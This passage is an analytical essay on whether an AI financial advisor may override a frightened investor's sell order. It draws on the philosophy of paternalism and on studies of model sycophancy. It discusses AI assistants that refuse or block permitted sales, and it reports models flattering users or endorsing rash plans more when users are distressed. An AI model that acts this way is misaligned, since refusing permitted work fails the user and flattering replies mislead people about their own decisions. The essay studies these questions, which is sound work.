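Some choices are still mistakes despite this objection. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more for identical electricity is probably making a mistake. Ana would also be making one if she paid more for one of two otherwise identical funds. Everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, but there is no such agreement on how to rank stocks and cash.

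Defenders of purification have also tried to justify it without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of the reasoning that produced them. An advisor could then point out that Ana's order conflicts with her wish to retire at 65, without assuming that a calmer Ana exists inside her. Ana could resolve the conflict by keeping her stocks or planning to retire later, so the advisor would still need her to say which she prefers.

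### What an outsider cannot know

Rizzo and Whitman argue that even if people do have true preferences, an outsider would struggle to discover them. Ana wants 80% in stocks when she is calm and none when she is frightened. An advisor could make her consistent by holding her to either figure or anything in between, but her inconsistency alone gives no reason to choose one level over another.

The outsider would also need to know how strong Ana's bias is, what she already does to control it, and whether it offsets another one. She may have decided years ago to sell her stocks if they ever lost a quarter of their value. Her sale would look like panic even though she was following a rule. In the cryptocurrency case, she may be far too optimistic, with only her dislike of losses holding her back. An advisor that talked her out of that dislike could make her choice worse.

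Rizzo and Whitman argue that outsiders choose badly for others, citing Joel Waldfogel's finding that people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts. Even friends and relatives did worse than the recipients, except for partners and possibly grandparents. But shopping is a weak guide to retirement saving, because people find out quickly whether they like a sweater, while Ana may not know for 20 years whether she chose the right portfolio.

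Sunstein has suggested looking at what well-informed people choose. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) reply that such people also tend to have higher incomes, so their choices may not suit anyone else. A well-informed investor with $2 million can wait out a crash that would ruin someone with $80,000 and no job.

Rizzo and Whitman mainly criticize governments, which have to write one rule for millions of people. An AI advisor can deal with Ana individually, so differences between people are less of an obstacle. But it still can't infer her preferences from her trading records, and software that predicts panic sales is mostly wrong about the people it flags. Rizzo and Whitman accept that experts can help individuals by giving advice, because a person can combine the advice with what only she knows.

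### Mistakes without true preferences

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim defends a narrower way of identifying mistakes. He doubts that people already have a complete set of preferences. He thinks they often weigh up what matters to them only when they have to choose, and may weigh it differently each time. But he argues that a choice can still be a mistake if it rests on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to.

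In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but it contains pears, and the red box she turned down contains apples. Her choice was a mistake because she was wrong about what the boxes contained, not because anything was wrong with her taste in fruit. An advisor could likewise correct Ana's belief about the price she will get for her funds without trying to change how much she minds losing money.

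Bernheim discards choices based on misunderstandings and keeps the rest, even when they conflict. If someone values an object at $3 in one setting and $5 in another, and understands it equally well in both, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. Suppose a well-informed Ana would choose 80% stocks when calm and 40% when frightened. On this approach, the advisor can't determine which is better for her, but it can rank selling everything below holding 40% if she would never choose it, calm or frightened, once she understood both options.

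Bernheim accepts that this leaves many cases undecided. He also refuses to assume that a person's long-range plan is what they really want. He makes an exception for addiction, where he thinks neuroscience supports treating some choices as mistakes. He suspects that economists who extend the idea to everything else are workaholics who want other people to live as they do.

Under his approach, it matters whether fear changes what people believe or how much risk they are willing to take. Guiso and colleagues found that the bank clients' average forecast of the stock market's one-year return fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, but the clients whose forecasts fell most were not reliably the ones who became most cautious. Correcting Ana's forecast might therefore do little to change how much risk she wants.

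### What the advisor can find out by asking

The doctor had to guess because the patient was unconscious. Ana is awake and typing, so the advisor can ask her.

The AI advisor could start by asking whether she needs any of the money soon, and how much. If she needs $12,000, she can sell bond funds and leave her stocks alone. It could then ask whether anything else has changed since she made her plan, such as her health, her family or when she hopes to retire. If so, the plan may be out of date, and her order is no longer good evidence of panic.

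Her beliefs about the market take more care to assess. Guiso and colleagues asked clients for the lowest and highest value that €10,000 in a broad stock fund might have a year later. An advisor could ask Ana the same about her $60,000. If she says it will certainly be worth nothing, she has misunderstood what a diversified fund is, and the advisor can explain. If she says between $40,000 and $80,000, her view is reasonable and she may simply not want to take that risk.

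Many people will struggle to answer. Some of the bank's clients gave a highest possible value of zero, which suggests they misunderstood the question. Of those who gave a forecast in 2007, 27% declined to give one in 2009. If Ana says she has no idea what will happen, the advisor shouldn't count that as a false belief.

The advisor should also ask how she wants it to treat her. She might want it to place the order without comment, argue with her, or help her find a smaller sale she could live with. Her answer at midnight may differ from the one she would have given last year, which raises the question of which answer the advisor should follow.

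Any of these answers could be wrong. Ana may be too embarrassed to say she lost her job, or she may say whatever gets the order through fastest. But suppose she replies that she needs no cash, nothing in her life has changed, her funds could rise or fall, and she hasn't slept properly since prices started falling. Then the advisor has found no false belief to correct. It has some reason to think that 80% in stocks was too much for her, and it can tell her what holding 40% would cost.

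## Paternalism and autonomy

Suppose Ana has answered the advisor's questions. She doesn't need cash and has her facts right, but she still wants to sell everything. If the firm that holds her account blocks the sale for her own good, it is acting paternalistically.

Autonomy includes a person's capacity to run her life by her own reasons and her authority to do so. Fear can weaken that capacity. Much of the disagreement about paternalism is over whether this gives someone else the authority to decide for her.

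### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when three conditions hold:

1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

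Blocking Ana's order meets all three conditions for paternalism if the firm does it only for her good. Telling her that her bond funds haven't fallen doesn't meet the first condition, interference, because a true fact takes no option away from her. Falsely telling her that the sale went through would meet it, since Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases of interference.

A chat assistant that won't explain how to sell is harder to classify. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's inheritance to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Ana has no obvious claim to the assistant's help either, and she can sell without it. But a firm that won't let her sell her funds does interfere with her liberty, because she owns them.

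### Soft and hard paternalism

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is (quoted in Arneson, *Mill versus Paternalism*, 1980). Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalists would sometimes also stop people who know what they are doing and have chosen it freely.

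A soft paternalist could hold Ana's sell order while checking whether she understands it. If her answers show that she does, the soft paternalist has to let the sale go ahead, and only a hard paternalist could keep blocking it.

Paternalists also disagree about whether they may interfere with people's goals or only with how people pursue them. Dworkin's example is a man about to jump out of a window. If he thinks he will float to the ground, he is wrong about a fact, so even someone who would never interfere with another person's values could restrain him. If he jumps because he believes in being spontaneous, stopping him means overruling his values.

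Ana's sale could be either kind of case. If retiring at 65 matters most to her and she thinks cash is the surest way to get there, she has probably chosen a poor means. If she would rather sleep well now and retire on less, a firm that blocks the sale is replacing her judgment about that trade-off with its own.

### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain adults only to prevent harm to others. But he allowed anyone to pull back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill thought this hardly infringes the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

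Mill argues that if crossing a bridge is risky but not certain to cause harm, others may warn the walker but not stop him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

Ana's situation differs from the walker's in most ways. The walker is unaware that he faces certain danger, while Ana knows that prices could go either way and nobody can tell her which. There is also time to warn her before her fund order goes through.

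Mill lists excitement alongside childhood and delirium, which suggests that his exception for it covers only states much more severe than ordinary fear. Read literally, the exception would let an advisor block almost any large trade, because few people make full use of their judgment when a lot of money is at stake. If Ana can say what she is selling, what she will do with the cash and what she might lose, she can still reflect on her choice. The exception probably also doesn't cover the Italian bank clients who were more cautious months after the financial crisis.

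Even if panic qualifies, it justifies stopping her only while it lasts. That might be until morning, and her fund order won't go through until after that anyway. A cryptocurrency purchase can go through within seconds, so if Ana were too excited to take in a warning, Mill's exception would give the advisor a better reason to delay that purchase than to delay the panic sale.

### The argument for overriding Ana

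The argument for stopping the sale has four premises:

1. Selling everything will leave Ana worse off by her own standards.
2. The advisor can know this well enough to act on it.
3. Stopping her does more good than harm.
4. When the first three premises are true, the advisor may stop her without her consent.

The first two claims are already in doubt, because Ana may not have decided how much income she would give up for better sleep, and the advisor can't decide that for her. But suppose they are true.

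Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two common objections to paternalism. One is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. The other is that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Mill relied on both kinds of argument. Dworkin (1972), in an article also titled *Paternalism*, points out that an argument from results can support only a presumption against interference, because some interference will help. Anyone who wants to rule out interference completely has to rely on the value of choice itself.

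### Does stopping her do more good than harm?

Suppose a firm delays every order to sell everything after a crash. Some sellers are making a mistake, but others have good reasons to sell. If the delay saves each mistaken seller $2,000 and costs each of the others $1,000 in late rent and fees, it does more good than harm only when more than a third of the sellers are mistaken. If some of the others lose their homes and the average cost to that group rises to $10,000, more than five in six sellers would have to be mistaken.

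These sums are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them, since brokerage records don't show why people sold. The benefit to mistaken sellers also depends on how prices move afterward. A firm that blocked sales early in the 2008 crisis would have cost many of its customers money.

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends interference in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people respect each other's choices because they assume everyone is rational enough to run their own life, and that psychology has shown this assumption to be false in many situations. Better information often doesn't help. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite decades of warnings, and she thinks most smokers wished they had never started. She also rejects nudges, because they manipulate people while leaving them free to choose badly. She would have governments ban cigarettes, require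 people to save more and limit how much debt they can take on.

Conly wants to help people reach their own goals, not to change those goals. She would allow coercion only if it passes four tests, and blocking Ana's sale has trouble with each:

- The choice must conflict with the person's long-term goals. Selling conflicts with Ana's standing plan, but she may have changed her mind about the plan.
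- Coercion has to work. A firm can stop tonight's sale, but that helps only if Ana ends up better off. If she moves her account next week and sells everything there, the firm has only delayed her.
- The benefits must exceed the costs, including the psychological costs. Ana hasn't slept properly since prices fell, and blocking the sale would leave her exposed to the losses she fears.
- Coercion must be the most efficient way to get the result. The advisor could first tell her what holding 40% in stocks would cost and offer to sell half of them.

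Gentler methods don't always do better on the fourth test. Conly points out that people may prefer a firm rule to constant nagging. A month of nightly arguments with an advisor might bother Ana more than a single 48-hour delay.

Two of Conly's examples help show which financial choices her argument covers. New York City banned trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, after a year of asking restaurants to stop using them had achieved almost nothing. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to below 2%, and customers lost nothing they cared about because other fats taste just as good. The city also wanted to stop people from buying soda with food stamps, a form of public aid. Conly was doubtful about this plan, partly because people enjoy soda and could still buy it with their own money.

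Paying a higher fee for one of two identical funds is like eating trans fats, because the investor gets nothing for the extra cost. Ana's panic sale is more like buying soda, because she gets something she wants, a portfolio that lets her sleep. Conly's argument therefore gives an advisor more reason to block the expensive fund than her sale.

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, another defender of coercion, supports hard paternalism only when there is strong evidence that it meets several conditions, including that it protects the person from significant harm. An advisor that suspects panic only because of the time of night and a 25% market fall doesn't have that evidence.

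### Whose preferences does the manager follow?

Premise 3 assumes that whoever interferes will follow the other person's standards. *Do as I Do* (Buckle and Luhan, 2023) tested whether people do this when they invest for someone else. The study recruited 200 non-professionals in Britain as "money managers" through a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Each participant had £2.25 and could invest any part of it, in steps of 25p, in a risky project. The project had a two-thirds chance of losing the whole stake and a one-third chance of returning it with a profit of two and a half times the stake. A £1 investment therefore gained about 17p on average.

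Participants first invested for themselves. Then, as managers, they invested £2.25 for another participant, the client, making a separate decision for each of the ten amounts the client might have chosen. Only the decision that matched the client's real choice counted. Managers earned nothing from these decisions, so they had no financial reason to ignore what the client wanted.

On average, people invested £1.12 for themselves. The table shows some of the amounts they invested for others.

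| Client's own choice | Average amount managers invested | Difference from the client's choice |
|---|---|---|
| £0.00 | £0.89 | +£0.89 |
| £0.50 | £0.94 | +£0.44 |
| £1.00 | £1.07 | +£0.07 |
| £1.50 | £1.15 | −£0.35 |
| £2.25 | £1.26 | −£0.99 |

In Buckle and Luhan's study, managers took almost as much risk for clients who wanted none as for clients who had invested everything. In the main statistical model, managers invested about 60p more for the client for each extra £1 they had invested for themselves, but only about 22p more for each extra £1 the client had invested. Just 22 of the 200 managers followed the client's choice exactly in every case.

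A wish to maximize clients' earnings can't explain why managers raised the most cautious clients' expected earnings by about 15p but lowered the boldest clients' by about 16p, since investing more always raised expected earnings in this game. Still, when asked afterwards, 95 managers said that their decision would earn the client more than the client's own choice, and this group relied even more heavily on their own preferences.

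Buckle and Luhan also conclude that managers override clients more when the manager's and client's preferences are further apart. The managers did move further from the client's choice in those cases, but this would happen even if they always gave the client's wishes the same weight. The result therefore doesn't show that they gave those wishes less weight when the disagreement was larger.

The sums were tiny, and the managers had no professional duty to their clients. But Buckle and Luhan cite research by Foerster and others which found that real advisers' clients held portfolios closer to the adviser's risk tolerance than to the client's. By contrast, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) found in a different experiment that people who could impose an option on someone else gave that person's known preference about as much weight as their own.

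Buckle and Luhan's managers were also more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk. A human adviser with that habit might encourage Ana to move into cash. Conly expects people to make fewer errors when they choose for others, because they don't face the same temptation. But the managers had nothing at stake and still replaced their clients' preferences with their own.

### May the advisor stop her if it would help?

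According to premise 4, the advisor may impose the block without Ana's consent if it really would help her. Conly's example is a friend who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he didn't believe her warning. She thinks many bad choices are similar, because people often know the facts without grasping them vividly enough to act on them.

The antifreeze case supports only soft paternalism, since the friend is wrong about what is in the bottle. Conly also borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which a person crushed by a tree is unconscious and will die unless doctors amputate a leg. Most people would accept the amputation, but they would not accept taking a stranger's leg to save the patient. Conly concludes that it is easier to justify imposing a burden on someone when that person also benefits. But she acknowledges that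 Thomson would respect a conscious patient's refusal, and Ana is conscious and refusing.

Mill defended free choice partly because it develops people. He compared judgment to a muscle that grows only with use, and thought that people who let others plan their lives need no skill except imitation. Ana could live through several more market crashes before she retires. If the advisor blocks her every time she tries to sell, she may never learn how much risk she can bear.

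Conly replies that people don't reliably learn from being left alone. They imitate each other anyway, and they often stick with habits that make them unhappy. She thinks making good decisions with help can teach people to make better ones. This is plausible for Ana, who might learn more from staying invested through a recovery than from selling and guessing what would have happened. But she could get the same practice from an advisor that argued with her and then let her decide.

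Seana Shiffrin objects to the attitude behind paternalism. She holds that paternalists substitute their own judgment for someone else's on a matter that person has a right to control. LSE's *Identity Threat* gives the example of Tina, who influences Ursula's decision about what to study because she thinks she can choose better than Ursula. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education and still resent the interference, because knowing more doesn't give Tina the right to choose for her.

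Conly answers that an accurate judgment isn't an insult. For example, it isn't insulting to assume that the average person can't do quantum mechanics. She also denies that paternalists have to think themselves superior, because everyone makes these mistakes. People can make rules while they're calm to protect everyone, including themselves, when they aren't calm.

This is a good answer to the charge that paternalists call people stupid, but not to Ursula's objection that the decision belongs to her. She has already admitted that Tina judges better. Ana could likewise accept that she is frightened, that the advisor knows more about markets, and that she may regret selling. None of this transfers her authority over her savings to the advisor. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism*, Fox (2019) denies that paternalism involves any special insult, but still holds that it fails to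 recognize someone as a person who is owed respect.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden bases his argument on opportunity rather than respect. He argues that it is in people's interest to have more opportunities to get what they might want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. He would leave Ana free to act on either her calm preference or her frightened one and treat both choices as hers, without trying to work out which preference is real.

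Conly points out that having fewer choices can be a relief. She doesn't want to study every food additive, for example, and is glad for someone else to do it. Ana might likewise be glad to have no "sell everything" button at midnight. But if so, the advisor can ask for her consent beforehand. A panic sale could also reduce her later opportunities, because she may have to work past 65 if she misses a recovery. Sugden's approach provides no way to weigh her freedom tonight against her freedom in 20 years.

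Mill accepted one limit of this kind. He thought nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up all future freedom. Selling stock funds is far less drastic. Ana can buy them back the next day, though perhaps at a higher price, and she still has $80,000 to spend or invest. Even if she lost nearly all of it in a cryptocurrency, she would still be free to make other choices, but with far less money.

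Premise 4 is therefore convincing when the person is wrong about a fact or is too distressed to take in a warning. Ana understands what she is doing and has heard the warning, so a benefit alone doesn't justify stopping her.

### What changes when the interferer is an AI advisor

Conly gives elected governments the power to coerce because voters can replace them and change their laws. She explicitly doesn't want private individuals interfering in each other's lives. Ana never elected her AI advisor, but she chose it and can leave, so in that respect a block is less serious than a law she can't escape. However, she may have hired the advisor for its opinions, not to control her account, and moving the account could take days. The freedom to leave also makes blocking less effective, because the clients most determined to sell have the strongest reason to switch to a service that won't stop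 them.

An AI advisor also applies the same rule to a very large number of people. A human advisor with 100 clients would probably see no panic sales even in a month like October 2008, when about 0.3% of households made one. A firm with a million customers would see about 3,090. If one in ten of those sellers needed the money, a rule that blocked all the sales would leave 309 people short of cash in the same month. But the firm could test the rule on some customers first, learn from more cases than any human advisor could, and correct the rule for everyone at once.

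A uniform rule may also be less insulting. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* discusses Nicolas Cornell's view that an act is paternalistic when it expresses that the actor knows better about something that is normally the other person's business. Telling Ana that the software has detected panic in her writing singles her out in a way that a 48-hour wait on every large sale doesn't. Still, a rule that responds to individuals might make fewer mistakes.

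The software has nothing to lose and feels no fear, so its advice may be steadier than that of a friend who has also just lost a quarter of his money. But an adviser with nothing to lose won't necessarily follow the client's wishes, as Buckle and Luhan's managers showed. A language model can also have its own bias, as GPT-4o did when a research summary changed how heavily it weighed losses. Steady advice is worth listening to, but Ana is the one who has to live on her savings if it is wrong, which is a reason to leave the final decision with her.

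The firm behind the advisor may profit from interfering. A robo-advisor that charges 0.25% a year earns $200 a year from Ana's $80,000 and loses that income if she withdraws the money. If it blocks the withdrawal partly to keep the fee, it doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, because her good isn't its only reason. Mill thought that if people are free to do something, others should generally be free to advise them to do it. He hesitated only over advisers who make their living by promoting something harmful, such as the owners of gambling houses. A broker that earns money on every trade is closer to that case when it encourages Ana to trade more.

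The developer of a chat assistant usually earns nothing from keeping a user in stocks. It may charge her for a subscription, which she could cancel if the assistant keeps arguing with her. That gives the developer a reason to build an assistant that does what she asks.

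## Going along with the user

Even an assistant that can't stop Ana's sale has to answer her message, and the simplest answer is to help her sell. The case for helping is stronger than it may seem, partly because an advisor can carry out an instruction without pretending to agree with it.

### The case for complying

The money belongs to Ana. That doesn't oblige an assistant to help her sell, but she came for help and needs some even if she has made up her mind. If her funds are in a traditional American retirement account, she can sell them and leave the cash in the account without paying tax. If she withdraws the $80,000 at 45, she will generally owe income tax on it plus a 10% penalty of $8,000. Someone who types "sell everything" at midnight may not have noticed the difference between selling and withdrawing, and an assistant that won't discuss the sale can't point it out.

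The advisor may also be wrong, including in the case where Ana has lost her job. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 told simulated people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. If an assistant gave Ana this advice and then refused to help with the sale, it would be overriding a sensible plan in favor of a worse one. The advisor should still explain its opinion, because Ana can check its reasons against what she knows about her own life and reject them if they don't fit, which she can't do with a bare refusal.

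If the assistant refuses, Ana may turn to a worse source. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers are often expensive and sometimes give poor advice, have conflicts of interest or commit misconduct, and that popular finance books contain fallacies. A human adviser is also unlikely to be available at midnight, so Ana would probably try a search engine, an investing forum or another chatbot.

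People can use this last argument to excuse almost anything. A broker could use it to defend selling worthless coins. It also depends on Ana continuing to look, when she might give up and go to bed. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 people like her, and 20 drop the idea while 80 sell without further advice. Refusing then works better than cheerfully agreeing. But if the assistant had told all 100 what the sale might cost and offered to help them sell less, more than 20 might have changed their plans, and those who needed the cash would have got it. Nobody seems to have measured where refused users go or what they do there, so either reply could work better in practice.

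The case for going along with her is weaker when Ana wants to put everything into a soaring cryptocurrency. The money is still hers, but the advisor is much less likely to be wrong when it tells her that a single coin is a bad place for all her retirement savings. The purchase also meets no urgent need. Since the order can go through within seconds, an advisor that complies should warn her before placing it.

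### How compliance differs from sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit. It affects the opinion an advisor gives, whereas compliance means doing what the user asks, so either can occur without the other.

Suppose one assistant tells Ana she is smart to get out before things get worse, then lists the steps for selling. Another tells her that nobody knows whether prices will keep falling, that she could miss a recovery, and that selling half her stock funds would give up about half as much expected return as selling all of them. It then lists the same steps. Both assistants comply, but only the first is sycophantic. An assistant could also flatter her while refusing, for example by telling her she has good instincts and is too clever to need its help.

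Agreement isn't always sycophantic. If Ana has lost her job and wants to sell $12,000 of bond funds to cover the rent, an honest advisor will agree with her. One way to test for sycophancy is to keep the facts the same, change what the user wants to hear, and see whether the assessment changes. If an assistant tells Ana that stocks are likely to fall further because she wants to sell, and tells her brother that they are likely to recover because he wants to hold, it is flattering at least one of them.

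Feelings complicate this test because they can affect which investments suit someone. Ana loses sleep over her stocks, which is a good reason for her to own fewer of them, so an advisor may reasonably recommend different portfolios to her and her brother. Her lost sleep doesn't justify giving them different forecasts for the same fund.

Models learn to agree with users partly because one stage of training rewards answers people like. In 2024, Mrinank Sharma and others showed that this stage can encourage agreement, since people sometimes prefer an answer that supports their view to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable.

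### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom among the company's concerns, along with safety. The February 2025 version comes closest to Ana's case. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced that version, says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering people with an agenda, but give critical feedback when appropriate.

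*Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes a more specific line from the same version. OpenAI tells the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and says it "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. "May" allows ChatGPT to argue with Ana but doesn't require it to. The line also leaves open how ChatGPT should work out what her best interests are, which is the hardest part of her case.

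*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) covers risky personal choices more directly. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic regards flattery as harmful and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and it warns that refusing to help also has drawbacks.

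Under either document, the assistant should tell Ana why it is worried and then respect her decision. Anthropic's rule applies less clearly if she has children who depend on her savings, because they would also be at risk. The assistant could ask whether she does, though few people would call it wrong for a parent to move money into cash.

These documents describe what the companies want. Several groups of researchers have tested what the models do.

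### Upset users and rash plans

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han et al., 2026) tested whether a user's distress makes models more supportive of a bad plan. In each of its three cases, an office worker wants to quit a job on weak evidence. One wants to become a full-time writer after a year of posting essays online, with about 500 followers, $75 a month in income and six months of savings. Another wants to take out a loan to expand an online shop that has made a profit in only one month. The third wants to study abroad and settle there, with no job or visa arranged.

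Each case had three versions. In the first, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the second, the user spread the same facts over several messages without expressing emotion. In the third, the user gave the same facts over the same number of messages as in the second, but also expressed burnout, loneliness and desperation. The would-be writer now said "I can only breathe when I write". The user announced the decision, asked whether it was a good choice, and, after the model replied, asked it to say that everything would be fine.

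The experiment is useful because it includes a version with several messages but no emotion. Upset people tend to write more, so comparing long emotional conversations with short calm ones couldn't show whether a model was responding to the emotion or the length.

Shin and colleagues ran the three versions of the three cases six times on each of six models, for 324 conversations. Another language model, which was not told which version it was scoring, rated the replies on eight items, including encouragement, praise and warnings about money. The researchers combined these ratings into an endorsement score from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for the single message and 18.6 for the longer calm conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. With added distress, the average rose to 31.5.

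| Model | Calm, several messages | Distressed, several messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The rise was statistically significant in every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which tended to respond more cautiously when users showed signs of vulnerability. Paying for a company's best model didn't reliably help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest increase. All three companies have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them.

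Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring and was also one of the models in the test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored every conversation, the average increase was 13.9 points, close to the original 12.9. Two of the researchers scored a sample of replies by hand. They ranked the replies in roughly the same order but gave scores about 24 points higher, so the scale is better for comparing replies than for judging how strongly a model endorsed a plan.

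The score also mixes substance with tone. Each of the eight items contributes up to 12.5 points, and one of them is a supportive tone, which isn't a fault when the user is burnt out. A model that kept all its warnings but went from cold to very kind could gain 12.5 points, nearly the whole average increase. The total doesn't separate the rise due to kindness from the rise due to weaker warnings.

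Distress can also be relevant to the decision. A person who says a job is becoming unbearable has given a reason to leave it, even though their income and savings haven't changed. An honest advisor might then be more sympathetic to their leaving. But it should still warn the would-be writer that $75 a month won't pay the rent, and it could suggest looking for a different job first.

None of the cases involved selling investments. The would-be writer wants to take a risk, while the frightened Ana wants to get rid of one, so an assistant's usual warnings about risk might encourage her panic sale. The results apply more directly to the Ana who wants to buy the cryptocurrency, although she is excited and the users in the experiment were desperate.

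### Slanted advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that AI models moved people away from their initial leanings on average, even though the models lean toward what people want to hear. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, chosen from 30 tasks such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to decide without AI, to chat with a standard AI model, or to chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic.

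The standard model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. For every 100 arguments against a user's leaning, it gave about 163 in favour. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to the AI. The gap between the two groups was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without AI. In a made-up example, people leaning toward stocks put 70% of their money into them without advice, and people leaning away put in 30%. If advice changed these figures to 65% and 35%, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30. Because the measure compares groups, some people could still have moved further in the direction they were already leaning.

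The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap between the groups.

Their explanation is that the model's replies also contained useful information, including points that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, a person who leans toward selling might receive five arguments for it and three against. If she already knew all five but had thought of only one of the three, the only arguments new to her are the two for holding.

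Sycophancy still had an effect. The more sycophantic model was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and the model narrowed the gap less. People who used it ended up about as far apart as those who had no AI.

Both experiments can be right because they measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared a model's replies to calm and distressed users, but not what the users then did. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the choices of people with and without advice. An upset person may get worse advice than a calm one and still choose better than she would have without any. Even the distressed users in the first experiment got replies that scored only 31.5 out of 100 on average, so most models probably still gave them some warnings.

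But the participants in the second experiment had not just lost $20,000, and they showed their leaning by pressing a button, a much weaker commitment than deciding to sell everything. Someone who wants reassurance may skim the arguments against her, and if her distress also makes the model more agreeable, the information might no longer outweigh the model's slant. An experiment that randomly assigned upset investors to use an assistant or not, then tracked their trades, would settle this better than either of these studies.

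A smaller experiment on investing found both effects. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave 374 people either a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information while they made investment decisions for real money. According to the paper's summary, people with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but the chatbot also strengthened their tendency to seek confirmation of what they already believed. Staying invested would help Ana if she is panicking, but seeking confirmation could leave her more certain of whatever she believed when she opened the chat.

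### Do users reward flattery?

If people prefer flattering advisors, competition will push developers to build them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people want more flattery than they already get. Participants rated the more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The standard model was already quite flattering, so it may have given participants as much flattery as they wanted.

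The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the standard model, and newer models were no worse than older ones. If an assistant refuses Ana and she goes to another chatbot, she will probably get a similar mixture of flattery and information there, which weakens the argument that refusing her will send her to a worse source. Refusing her also achieves little, because the next assistant will probably help.

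*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence among real investors. It examined questions they had put to an AI platform and found that answers with more accurate trading signals drew more positive feedback and kept people using the service. Traders find out within days whether a signal was any good. Feedback is less likely to correct flattery about long-term decisions like Ana's, because few people will go back years later to rate an answer.

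### Following the advice for a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated what would happen if people took an AI model's advice every year of their adult lives. For each simulated person, they picked a request written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its details with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered the request, and a second language model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay and market returns at random and repeated the process for the next year.

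The advice would have improved on what most respondents were doing. Many had little saved, whereas almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30. Nearly everyone in the simulation also owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share in stocks declined after 45. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

The model was less good at adjusting to circumstances. It favoured round numbers and simple rules, and told retired people to spend too little of their savings. When given a more careful request that set out the person's finances and asked it to act in their best interest, the model handled changes in income better but still didn't rebalance portfolios.

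The advice also differed between men and women. Simulated people whose requests came from men had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those whose requests came from women, mainly because the model recommended more stocks to men. To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't mention the writer's sex and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds came from differences in what men and women had written, and the rest came from the label alone.

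Going along with the user can do harm even without flattery. A person who asks only about safe investments may get a good answer and never hear that she could afford more risk. A human adviser would be expected to ask how much risk she could afford, though many don't.

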